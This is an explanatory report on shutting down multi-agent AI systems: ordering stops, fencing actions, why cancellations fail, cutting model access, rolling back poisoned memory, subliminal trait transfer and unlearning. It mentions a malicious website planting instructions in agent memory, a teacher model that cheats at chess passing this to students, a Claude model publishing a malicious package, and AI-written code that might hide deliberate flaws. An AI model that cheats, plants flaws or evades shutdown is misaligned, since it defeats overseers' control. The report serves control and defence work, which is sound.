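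Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that pausing S for an hour costs R2 £500, and that a bad instruction in M could lead S to make a £50,000 mistake in that time. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the mistake is more than 1 per cent (500 ÷ 50,000). If S can only search public websites and the worst likely result is a £1,000 error, the chance would have to be more than 50 per cent.

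The times in the log can shorten the list of agents to check. If S last read M on Monday and A first saw the malicious website on Tuesday, S could not have got the website's instructions from M, although A might have sent them to S directly. If S read M on Wednesday, the operator needs to check W as well, because S may have repeated the instructions when it started W or in a later message.

Blocking S's access to M would prevent further reads, but S might still have the instructions in its working context or notes. The operator could restart S from a state saved before Wednesday and give it R2's task again. R2 would lose the work S had done since that save, but S would not have to stop permanently. Somebody would still have to clean M separately, and S should not read it again until then.

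## Stopping the agents and services in a safe order

When R1 withdraws its permission in the worked example, P, A, B, J, V and X should stop. S and W should carry on with R2's work, and the payment service should keep running C. Ending B first would start J and lose whatever B held in memory. If C still uses one of R1's credentials, cancelling them too early would stop payments. The operator therefore has to do much of a safe shutdown while the agents are still running.

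### Eight steps and their order

The sequence below includes a *fence*, a barrier at the point where an action takes effect. It blocks requests made under withdrawn permission, even if the agent that sent them is still running.

| Step | In the example | Reason for its position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Copy logs and lists of running processes | Later steps destroy some of it |
| 2. Forbid new delegation | Refuse new agents, tasks and schedules under R1 | The list of things to stop could otherwise keep growing |
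| 3. Disable jobs that a stop would trigger | Remove J's schedule and trigger | J starts when B's signal ends |
| 4. Move essential services to a replacement | Give C credentials that belong to the payment team | Steps 5 and 6 could otherwise stop payments |
| 5. Fence the points where actions take effect | Databases, email and payment systems refuse requests under R1 | Cancelling credentials everywhere takes time |
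| 6. Withdraw credentials | Cancel R1's keys and tokens | Processes that the operator missed lose their access |
| 7. End processes | End P, A and B; have the partner end V and X | A last action before the end meets the fence |
| 8. Remove identities | Delete the agents' accounts | Investigators need the names to interpret the logs |

Lu proposes a pattern called coordinated shutdown that includes several of these steps and sets two rules about their order. Before stopping an agent, the operator must disable any task that would start if the agent's signal were lost. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. The order of the other steps depends on what each one could break.

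Preserving evidence shouldn't take long, because the operator can analyze it later. Copying a running agent's memory is slower, and some tools freeze the process while copying. Freezing B would interrupt its signal, so the operator should copy B's memory only after disabling J.

The ban on new delegation has to cover work given to existing agents. If the harness only blocked new agents from starting, A could still send S new tasks under R1's permission. The ban also has to cover *supervisors*, programs that restart an agent when it fails. A supervisor normally can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash, so the operator has to switch it off or change its settings before stopping the agent.

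When a service is moved, the old and new versions could both act during the change. If B has been issuing refunds and its replacement starts while B is still working, some customers may get two refunds. The operator can avoid this by preparing the replacement, fencing B's refunds and then turning the replacement on. Customers might wait a few minutes longer for a refund, but that is easier to put right than paying them twice. Such a gap would be unacceptable in Critch and Krueger's example of an aircraft in flight, where control has to pass without a break.

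Identities come last because deleting an account can leave log entries that nobody can match to an agent. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that treats cancelling a subtask and removing it as separate operations. Cancelling ends the process but leaves the subtask in the dependency graph for later audit, with a placeholder in place of its result. The planning agent should also change any later task that was waiting for the result, or the placeholder could end up in the final answer.

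### What happens if B stops before J

Suppose B sends its signal every minute, and J starts after three missed signals. J normally closes the day's accounts at 02:00. If the operator stops B at 15:00, J starts at about 15:03 and closes the accounts while the business is still trading.

Blocking B's network connection or cancelling the credential that B uses to send its signal would also end the signal and start J. The operator therefore has to disable J before taking either step, as well as before stopping B's process.

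To disable J, the operator has to remove both its schedule and its trigger, since either can start it. The operator should then check whether J is already running, because cancelling a schedule doesn't end a run in progress. If J is on a computer that the operator can't reach quickly, another program could send the signal J expects from B. This only delays J, which would start as soon as that program failed.

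### Why a cancellation message is only a request

A program usually stops a task on another system by sending a message asking it to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a program send a notice to cancel an earlier request. Under the specification, the receiver should stop work, but it may ignore the notice if it can't cancel the request or has already finished by the time the notice arrives. The sender should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled, so a program that follows the standard could discard the message showing that the action went ahead.

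The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to give each other tasks, also has an operation for cancelling a task, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. If B asks V to cancel, V can reply that the task can't be cancelled. Even if V agrees, X will keep working unless V or somebody else stops it too.

A confirmed cancellation may not stop an action, even within a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The main tests used small scripted programs without a language model, so the results depended only on the frameworks. Each tool recorded when its action took effect, and Khan compared that time with when the framework reported a stop.

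| Stop | What an operator might expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a run | No action afterwards | Late actions in all six frameworks |
| Setting a time limit | No action after the deadline | Late actions in four of the six |
| Pausing for approval | No action until somebody decides | Actions during the pause in all five that have this feature |
| Resuming after approval | Completed actions don't repeat | Actions ran twice in two frameworks, which share a design |

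Actions after a cancellation usually came from tools running on a separate *thread*, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. The framework stopped waiting for the thread but couldn't interrupt it. Another kind of tool, which hands control back to the framework while it waits, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested it, but not in the JavaScript one. An operator would see the same confirmation whether or not the tool had stopped.

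Pausing an agent for approval may not stop other actions it requested in the same step. Suppose an agent asks to change a database and send an email at once, and only the database change needs approval. The framework holds the change but sends the email, and rejecting the change can't undo that. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took place during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled after it did.

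It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In live tests with tasks designed to provoke the fault, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause. On τ-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault could not appear. A late action after a cancellation also normally involves only one tool call already under way, which is a small problem for a web search but a serious one for a payment.

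More robust software doesn't remove the problem. Khan also tested Temporal, a system that lets long tasks survive crashes. A task that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and took no further action. An otherwise identical task that didn't report its progress completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Developers therefore need to build regular checks into long tasks to see whether they should stop.

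Harnesses have the same difficulty with timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that once a harness accepts a stop, it should start no more tools, send no more requests to the model, withdraw open approval requests, and stop any helper agents. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start between checks, so the harness should check before every tool and every model request. One fault the paper lists is a harness that treated a stop as a failure if it arrived while the harness was waiting to retry. A harness with this fault could respond to the stop by trying the task again.

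### Putting a fence where actions take effect

A fence works whether or not the agent, its framework or its harness registers the stop. Khan built one called SoundGate, which runs outside the framework and must approve every action before it reaches another system. After a cancellation, it refuses any action from the cancelled run. SoundGate blocked every fault in Khan's tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if agents can't bypass it, and the evidence comes from a preprint in which Khan, the sole author, tested his own fix.

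The fence should make its final check as late as possible. Suppose B sends a payment instruction at 15:10:00, the operator cancels R1's permission at 15:10:02, and the payment system processes the instruction at 15:10:05. If the system checked B's permission only when the instruction arrived, it would still make the payment.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that checks again at the moment of action. It uses a lock so that it can't process an action and a stop command at the same time. The paper's workflow tests also show why clearing a queue of waiting actions isn't enough. When the alert came, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions, and the other 75 would come from work that had not yet run.

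Zhan and colleagues compared several ways of stopping a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and the assistant began to act on it. A separate automation agent never read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work:

| What the controller blocked | Faulty lamp commands | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|
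| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| The planner's faulty output | 13 | 10 |
| The planner's team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Every device command | 0 | 0 |
| Only the assistant's permission to control the lamp | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the planner's output was useless by then because the assistant had already read it. The last option also kept the assistant available to users, although about 33 of its answers still relied on the bad schedule. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers.

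Zhan and colleagues use a method they call *fence-then-prune* to find such a narrow stop without letting anything through in the meantime. The controller first holds more than it needs to, waits for each computer to confirm, and then releases whatever it didn't need to hold. The method assumes that agents aren't trying to evade the controls and that every protected action passes through the gateway.

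### Ending a parent with or without its children

Once the fence is working and the operator has withdrawn the credentials, ending processes is safer, but the operator still has to decide what happens to an agent's children. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, can record which objects own others. It offers three ways to delete an owner:

| Method | What Kubernetes does | If P owned A and B |
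|---|---|---|
| Background | Deletes the owner, then its dependents | P goes first, and A and B follow |
| Foreground | Marks the owner for deletion, then deletes the dependents before the owner | P's record remains until A and B have gone |
| Orphan | Deletes the owner and leaves its dependents | A and B keep running |

Background and foreground deletion are both *cascading*, because deleting the owner also deletes its dependents. Foreground deletion is more useful in a shutdown, because P's record still shows that the job is unfinished if A or B fails to stop. Orphaning suits a handover, where R2 wants to keep an agent that P started. If an object has two owners, Kubernetes keeps it until both are gone, which is similar to VERA's rule for S.

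In Kubernetes, deleting a running program may not stop it, because a controller often keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that are deleted. The operator has to delete the controller or set the number of copies to zero.

Kubernetes normally signals a program to shut down and, by default, ends it by force if it is still running after 30 seconds. This gives an agent time to complete a database change that would do damage if left half done. An operator can skip the wait with a forced deletion, but Kubernetes then removes its record of the program without confirming that the program has stopped. If it is still running, it becomes an orphan that no longer appears in the list. None of these methods reaches V and X, because a cluster's ownership records don't cover another company's computers.

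### Cutting off the model

An operator who doesn't trust the dependency graph can instead cut off E, the model endpoint. In the worked example, this stops six agents without anyone having to list them, but it doesn't stop J or X, and it interrupts R2's work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, and suggests controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the interim advice to 20 August 2026.

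How much stops depends on where the operator makes the cut:

| What to cut | Who can do it | What loses the model |
|---|---|---|
| The company's keys for E | The company | P, A, B, S and W, but not V if the partner has its own account |
| Network connections to E | The company | Agents on the networks that it controls |
| E itself | The model provider | All six agents and every other customer |
| Power to the data centre | The data centre's operator or its electricity supplier | Everything that runs there, once backup power ends |

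Separate keys can let the operator interrupt much less work. If S uses one key for R1's tasks and another for R2's, the operator can cancel R1's key and leave R2's active. With a single shared key, the operator has to interrupt both sets of tasks or neither.

Cutting off E doesn't stop actions that the model has already requested. If the model has just sent B's harness instructions for three database changes, the harness can make all three without calling E again. Some harnesses also switch to a backup model when the first doesn't respond, so the operator has to cut off the backup too. An agent that loses its model halfway through a job can't clean up its unfinished work, which is another reason to move essential services first when there is time.

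Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute for cutting access. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly if its operator refused to act. The authorities would first have to find the hardware, and would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres can also keep running on backup power after losing their grid connection, as happened in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, but even then they consider cutting grid power a weak backstop.

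### The harm a shutdown can do

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 article for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. They point out that the same kind of control can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. They recommend finding the least disruptive intervention that would end the incident and working out who controls it, since that may not be the system's developer. They accept that a serious incident may justify a more disruptive intervention.

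Stopping part of a group can be worse than stopping all of it. Suppose one agent orders stock and another cancels orders that exceed the budget. If the operator stops only the second, the first can keep ordering past the budget. Before stopping an agent, the operator should check what it prevents as well as what it produces. When agents restrain each other, the operator can fence them all at once and release them in pairs.

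Dependence on a system makes every option more disruptive. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to running the US energy grid, transport and communications. A faulty model at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, whereas a faulty control system at a water company could cut off the water supply. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. Some writers on AI safety call a system *un-unpluggable* when people depend on it too much to turn it off, even though the switch still works. If the staff who once ran a water plant by hand have left, moving the service to a replacement could take months.

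Pendleton and colleagues note that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and that the companies providing them increasingly use AI. Turning off a data centre to stop one agent could therefore affect the grid that powers the data centre.

After the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew two models, including Claude Fable 5, from everyone. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that this happened only days after Fable 5's release. Anyone whose agents called only Fable 5 would have had to change models or stop work.

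The model's short time on the market probably limited the damage, because few businesses could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be much more disruptive. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. Without agreed rules, a business can't know how much warning it would get, so it has reason to keep a second model ready.

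### Speed against continuity

The full sequence takes time, and the agents may do harm while the operator works through it. Suppose moving the payment service to a replacement takes 20 minutes. An immediate stop would interrupt payments for two hours, at a cost of £300 a minute:

120 × £300 = £36,000

Waiting is worthwhile if the agents are likely to cause less than £36,000 of harm in those 20 minutes, or £1,800 a minute. This comparison works for losses the company can repair or pay for. If the agents could injure someone or release a dangerous file, an average cost per minute is a poor guide, and the operator should usually stop them sooner.

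Agents can act much faster than people can make this decision. In Zhan and colleagues' smart-home test, the first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alert in a typical run. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine. An agent acting every 10 seconds could take 180 actions in that time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait.

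An automatic shutdown would also respond to false alarms. The damage from a false alarm depends on which steps the company automates. A fence is usually easy to lift, and an agent can often continue where it left off. Restarting a process that had unsaved work is harder. It therefore makes sense to automate the fence and let a person decide whether to end processes and delete accounts.

In an emergency, the operator can put up the fence first and return to the other steps afterwards. The fence must cover J as well as the agents, because blocking B's connections could stop B's signal. J might then start early, but the accounts system would reject its requests. If J only deletes files on its own computer, no outside system can block it, so the operator has to disable J before touching B, even in an emergency.

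## Dealing with the code, memory, data and models left behind

Once P, A, B, J, V and X have stopped, the payment service in the worked example still runs C, S can still read M, and anyone with a copy of F can still use it. The operator has to examine C, M and F separately.

### Sorting the artefacts

The operator can ask whether an artefact acts by itself, whether it steers something else that acts, and whether removing it would do more harm than leaving it.

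| Artefact | Acts by itself? | Steers something that acts? | Would removal do more harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (payment code) | Yes, on every payment | Yes, the payment service | Yes, until a replacement is ready |
| M (memory file) | No | Yes, S | Possibly, because R2 would lose accurate notes too |
| F (trained model) | No, somebody has to run it | Yes, if an agent or product uses it | Depends on who relies on it |

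C needs attention first because it is already handling money. M can wait once the operator has blocked S from reading it. Copies of F can also wait if they are in an archive, but not if they are answering customers.

The operator should also look for the dataset of P's outputs that F learned from. The dataset is easy to overlook because it does nothing until somebody trains another model on it. Restricting access to it is better than deleting it at once, because the company may need it to work out what F learned.

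An artefact's place in the table can change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that update their own memory, tools or models, notes that the same content may be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once an agent turns it into a rule for using tools. A note in M about a supplier's bank details would become far more dangerous if S started using it to fill in payment forms.

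### Rolling back memory and shared files

Suppose A copied a false claim from a website into M on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the harness condensed the week's notes into a summary and updated the search index. Deleting Tuesday's note would leave the claim in the summary and a trace of it in the index. The index stores each note's meaning as a list of numbers, and someone with those numbers can often reconstruct much of the text.

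In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented secret codes. They gave an agent a message containing a code, copied the message into a summary, and then deleted the original. A single question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never when the agent had not seen the code. In another test, the surviving records held only the separate parts of a code and a public rule for joining them. Three models still rebuilt the exact code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

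When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary derived from the deleted message, no agent recovered the code. But they had built the memory themselves and knew where everything in it came from. An operator can use this method only if the system recorded each memory's *lineage*, the sources it came from.

With those records, the operator can roll back M in five steps:

1. Block agents from reading M and anything derived from it.
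2. Save a copy of the files and their lineage where investigators can read it but agents can't.
3. Start from the false claim and follow the lineage forwards to every note, summary and index entry that came from it.
4. Remove what has no other support, and rebuild the summaries and indexes from what remains.
5. Let S read M again.

The first two steps put the material in *quarantine*. Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining material before deleting it, because a repair could otherwise erase the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. Quarantine also stops S from reading the claim while the operator traces it, and lets the operator restore a note removed by mistake. Chen and colleagues would also roll back saved plans, permissions, shared files and *skills*, which are reusable instructions an agent can load for later tasks.

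Removing everything the false claim influenced could discard a lot of good information. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a fact when another conversation also supports it. After a deletion, the system withdraws the affected summaries from search until it has rebuilt them. If A had found the supplier's address in two sources, the address could stay in M after the operator removed one source.

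It is harder to decide what counts as a source. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, count everything the model could see when it wrote a memory. This is cautious, since the model may have ignored most of it, but a narrower rule could miss a detail that the model copied. The drawback is that one deletion can affect many memories. If the operator removes each source with probability *p*, and a memory has *f* sources, the chance that the memory survives is about:

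(1 − *p*)^*f*

When the operator removes 1 per cent of sources, a memory with 4 sources has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, but one with 100 sources has only a 37 per cent chance. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, removing 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it had worked from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the model's answers. A developer who expects to need a rollback should therefore have agents write memories from small amounts of text.

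Deletion may also leave copies in backups and unused parts of a database. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, an attacker who stole all the storage recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. They also found that a version of Mem0, the agent memory system mentioned earlier, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Their design encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable. When secrets were deleted this way, the attacker recovered none of them. This deletion can't be undone, so investigators would have to copy any evidence they needed beforehand.

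Condensed notes often lack this lineage, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that there is then no record to guide a deletion. The operator must either treat the whole summary as suspect or restore a version of M saved before Tuesday. Restoring is simpler, but R2 loses every accurate note that agents have added since that version was saved.

### What a model can learn from another model's outputs

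F is harder to check than M because nobody can read a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, as a list of facts. F may also be unsafe even if P's outputs contained nothing harmful, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*.

The experiment uses a teacher model and a student model, both made from the same base model:

1. Researchers give the teacher an instruction, such as to love cats.
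2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train the student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on only the teacher's numbers, the student often names the animal the teacher prefers. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared base model. If both models start with the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to match the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can give the student the same preference.

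The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats. After full training, which can change every weight, the student named the cat 3 per cent of the time. They also used LoRA, a common and cheaper method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. With the smallest possible addition, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time. Both figures come from the settings that gave the strongest transfer for each method, so 87 per cent is not a typical result.

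Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had argued that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. It disappeared with full training, and mostly disappeared when the test used a different standing instruction from training. Feng and colleagues, however, found that full training could also transfer the preference, but needed far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer after full training in a small model. Nief and colleagues' finding about the standing instruction is still useful to an operator, because a test of F could miss the preference if it used the wrong instruction.

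A liking for cats is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that more serious traits can transfer:

| What the teacher did | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat in a computer chess game | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% for the untrained student |
| Answered in French if the prompt had a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% for prompts without one |
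| Counted letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the untrained student |

The training data contained only numbers for the first two traits, and answers to unrelated requests for letter counting. However, the chess and French students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words or numbers, which carry more information than its finished answers. When another student learned the French rule from finished answers alone, it needed 50 times as many number lists and responded in French to at most 17.0 per cent of the relevant prompts. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

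### How much the shared base model matters

Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting to a student from a different model family. It scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for a similar student whose teacher had no special training. But Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between small models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. They counted students that showed the teacher's preference more strongly than every comparison student:

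| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a different base model therefore greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. These experiments used small models and animal preferences, so the percentages might not apply to F.

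The operator needs to find out which base model F started from, because the risk is greatest if it was the model behind E, which P also used. The reason for the shutdown also matters. P may have had no harmful trait to pass on if R1's project simply ended, but if P had learned to cheat or had been following malicious instructions, removing suspicious text from F's training data would not be enough to show that F is safe.

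A test of F is more informative if the company can train a second copy the same way on outputs from an agent without the fault. Differences between F and the copy would point to P's influence. The company should test with the same standing instructions used in training and vary the prompts, because a tester who never used a female name would have missed the French rule.

### Deleting, retraining or unlearning

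If F has a harmful trait, the company can delete F, retrain it without P's outputs, or try *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of selected data.

| Method | What it should remove | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | F and everything it learned | Products that use F stop working, and other copies may survive |
| Retraining | Whatever F learned from P's outputs | Training can be expensive, and the company must identify all of those outputs |
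| Unlearning | Selected information or behaviour | The information may still be recoverable |

Unlearning is attractive because retraining a large model from scratch often costs too much. However, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models can still reveal the information if somebody rephrases a question or translates it into another language. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests from 2024 in which further training restored more than 88 per cent of what leading methods had apparently removed. Even harmless training on an unrelated task can partly reverse unlearning, which is a problem for any company that regularly updates its models.

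Newer methods have not solved this. The method in *BLADE* (2026) still becomes less effective when researchers train the model on the forgotten data again. That is a severe test, since a model that had never seen the data would also learn from it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, with a model retrained without the data. Its method resists relearning better than several others, but not as well as retraining does.

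Unlearning also normally requires examples of what the model should forget. An operator could list a secret that appeared in P's outputs, but a hidden tendency to cheat might not appear in any one output. Testing whether F still reveals the secret would not show whether it still cheats.

Retraining may cost less than it seems. If F is an existing model that the company trained further on P's outputs, the company can return to the original model and repeat only the later training, without those outputs. This works only if the company kept the original model and knows which training data came from P. It should also check whether anyone used F's outputs to train another model.

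Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete data and models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and any face recognition models and algorithms it had developed using Ever users' photos or videos.

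The order covered the models because of the data used to build them, so the commission didn't have to measure what each model had learned. This approach avoids the difficulty of testing for hidden traits, but it can also lead to the destruction of a model that learned almost nothing from the data. Like retraining, it depends on knowing which models used which data.

### When there is too much code to remove

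The worked example has one piece of AI-written code in use, but a real company may have an enormous amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its main software) in May 2026. If this self-reported figure is roughly right, removing everything Claude wrote would leave very little working software, and the code that people wrote might depend on what was removed.

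Reviewing all the code an AI system has written could be impractical. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week and an AI system writes 800 of them. After a year, there would be 41,600 AI-written changes to check. At half an hour each, the review would take 20,800 hours, or about 12 engineers working full time for a year. Rewriting the code would take longer, and a company that used the same AI system to do it could reintroduce the fault it was trying to remove.

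The alternative is to review code according to the harm it could do:

| Priority | Type of code | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Moves money, handles credentials, starts agents or controls equipment | Have a person review it now, and turn it off if it is unsafe |
| Medium | Accepts outside data or supports many other services | Run automated checks and have a person examine what they find |
| Low | Produces internal reports or has little access | Check a sample, and review the rest when somebody next edits it |

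C is high priority because it handles payments. If 5 per cent of the changes fall into this group, ten engineers would need about two and a half weeks to review all 2,080. The operator can narrow the search further if the fault began on a known date or affected only one version of the model. If no service uses a piece of code, the operator can usually delete it without a detailed review.

If reviewers check a random sample of 300 low-priority changes and find no serious fault, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such changes have one they would recognise. But 1 per cent of the remaining 39,520 changes is nearly 400. Sampling is useful for finding common mistakes, but much less useful if the AI system may have hidden a few deliberate flaws. In that case, the company should review more of the code and give the rest as few permissions as possible.

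### Lasting effects on an organisation

People may also keep working in ways that an AI system introduced. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title as a term for the institutional, social and technical effects that remain after an organisation withdraws a system. It identifies six kinds and illustrates them with two cases.

The first is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from past hiring decisions, most of which had favoured men, and gave lower scores to applications containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool. The second is an algorithm that Dutch tax authorities used from 2013 to 2019 to identify possible fraud in childcare benefit claims.

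| Kind of debris | What remains | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Harm that nobody has repaired | About 26,000 Dutch families wrongly accused, and more than 1,600 children removed from their homes |
| Legitimacy | Loss of trust | The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 |
| Accountability | Nobody takes responsibility for repair | In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised Dutch victims had received compensation |
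| Procedural | Work routines that still assume the system exists | Inferred for Amazon |
| Capability | Staff who have lost the skill to do the work | Inferred for Amazon |
| Data | Records that contain the system's judgements | Neither case documents this |

Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. The Dutch evidence is much stronger, because it comes from a parliamentary inquiry, government figures and an investigation by Amnesty International. It shows that withdrawing a system does not repair the harm done while it was running. But officials' conduct contributed to that harm, so it can't all be attributed to the algorithm. There is also little evidence from the case on whether staff kept following the algorithm's methods after it was withdrawn.

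The evidence is therefore weakest for the three effects inside an organisation that an operator could most easily overlook. They are still plausible, and some take little effort to check. If P rated suppliers, the operator can search the purchasing records for those ratings and mark where they came from. The operator can also ask the purchasing team whether any form still requires a rating, and whether anyone can compare suppliers without P.

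Frimpong proposes a formal procedure for withdrawing an AI system. It includes saving the system's decisions, checking for contaminated data, giving people a way to challenge past decisions and naming someone responsible for the remaining risks. He doesn't report a trial of it. He notes that a company has little reason to follow it voluntarily, because the records could be used against the company. He expects the procedure to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to companies that report their failures honestly.

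## Reaching the parts that other organisations run

In the worked example, V runs on the partner company's computers, and so does X, which V started. The first company can cancel R1's permission and make its own databases refuse V's requests, but it can't end either process. It may not know that X exists.

The partner's systems may also keep accepting a permission that R1 has withdrawn. In their guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies warn that attackers can exploit out-of-date approvals in systems that check permissions only at start-up. The same design would also make a shutdown less effective. If the partner's test servers checked V's permission in the morning and stored the result, V could keep using them for the rest of the day, even after R1 had cancelled the permission.

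### Who can stop what

Several organisations control something that V or X needs or affects, and each sees a different part of what the agents do:

| Organisation | What it can stop | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| First company | R1's permission and access to its own services | Requests that V sends to those services |
| Partner company | Both processes | Both agents, if it logs what V starts |
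| Developer of the agent software | Sessions on its own servers; elsewhere it can only issue an update | Whatever data customers send back |
| Provider of E | V's calls to E | V's requests and the model's replies, but not what V does next |
| X's model provider | X's calls to its model | X's requests, but probably not who started X |
| Cloud host | Any machines that the partner rents from it | Network traffic and computing use, but usually not their purpose |
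| Package registry | New downloads of a package | Uploads and downloads, but not copies that people pass on |
| Affected third party | Access to its own systems | What an agent did there, but often not whose agent it was |

Only the partner can end both processes. The two model providers could together leave V and X without a model. But the first company has no contract with X's provider and would have to convince it that the request was genuine. That provider has reason to be careful, since a company could use a false complaint to shut down a competitor's agents.

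A package registry could remove the malicious package that a Claude model published, which would prevent new downloads but would not affect the copies on the 15 systems that had already run it.

It can also be unclear who should decide. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the decision belongs to the company that sold the software or to its customer's head of IT. Jason Rebholz, whose company sells tools for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. V is a harder case because it is an outside agent that the first company chose to work with.

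No single organisation has all the evidence either. TechRadar points out that an AI company can see what its agent requested, but only the organisation that received the request can see what happened as a result. The first company should therefore send V's task number, start time and credentials to the partner and ask for a list of everything V started. Saul recommends listing an AI system's delegation tokens and the trust settings between its services before any incident. With that list, the first company could tell the partner almost immediately what to look for.

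### Withdrawing authority under agency law

Agency law covers what happens when one party, the *principal*, authorises another, the *agent*, to act for it. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or an organisation. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. So if the first company has a legal agent here, it is the partner and not V.

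A principal can normally withdraw authority at any time by telling the agent, even if this breaks a contract between them. If the agent has appointed someone else to do part of the work, that person's authority generally ends too. This resembles recursive revocation in a database, except that the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent learns of it.

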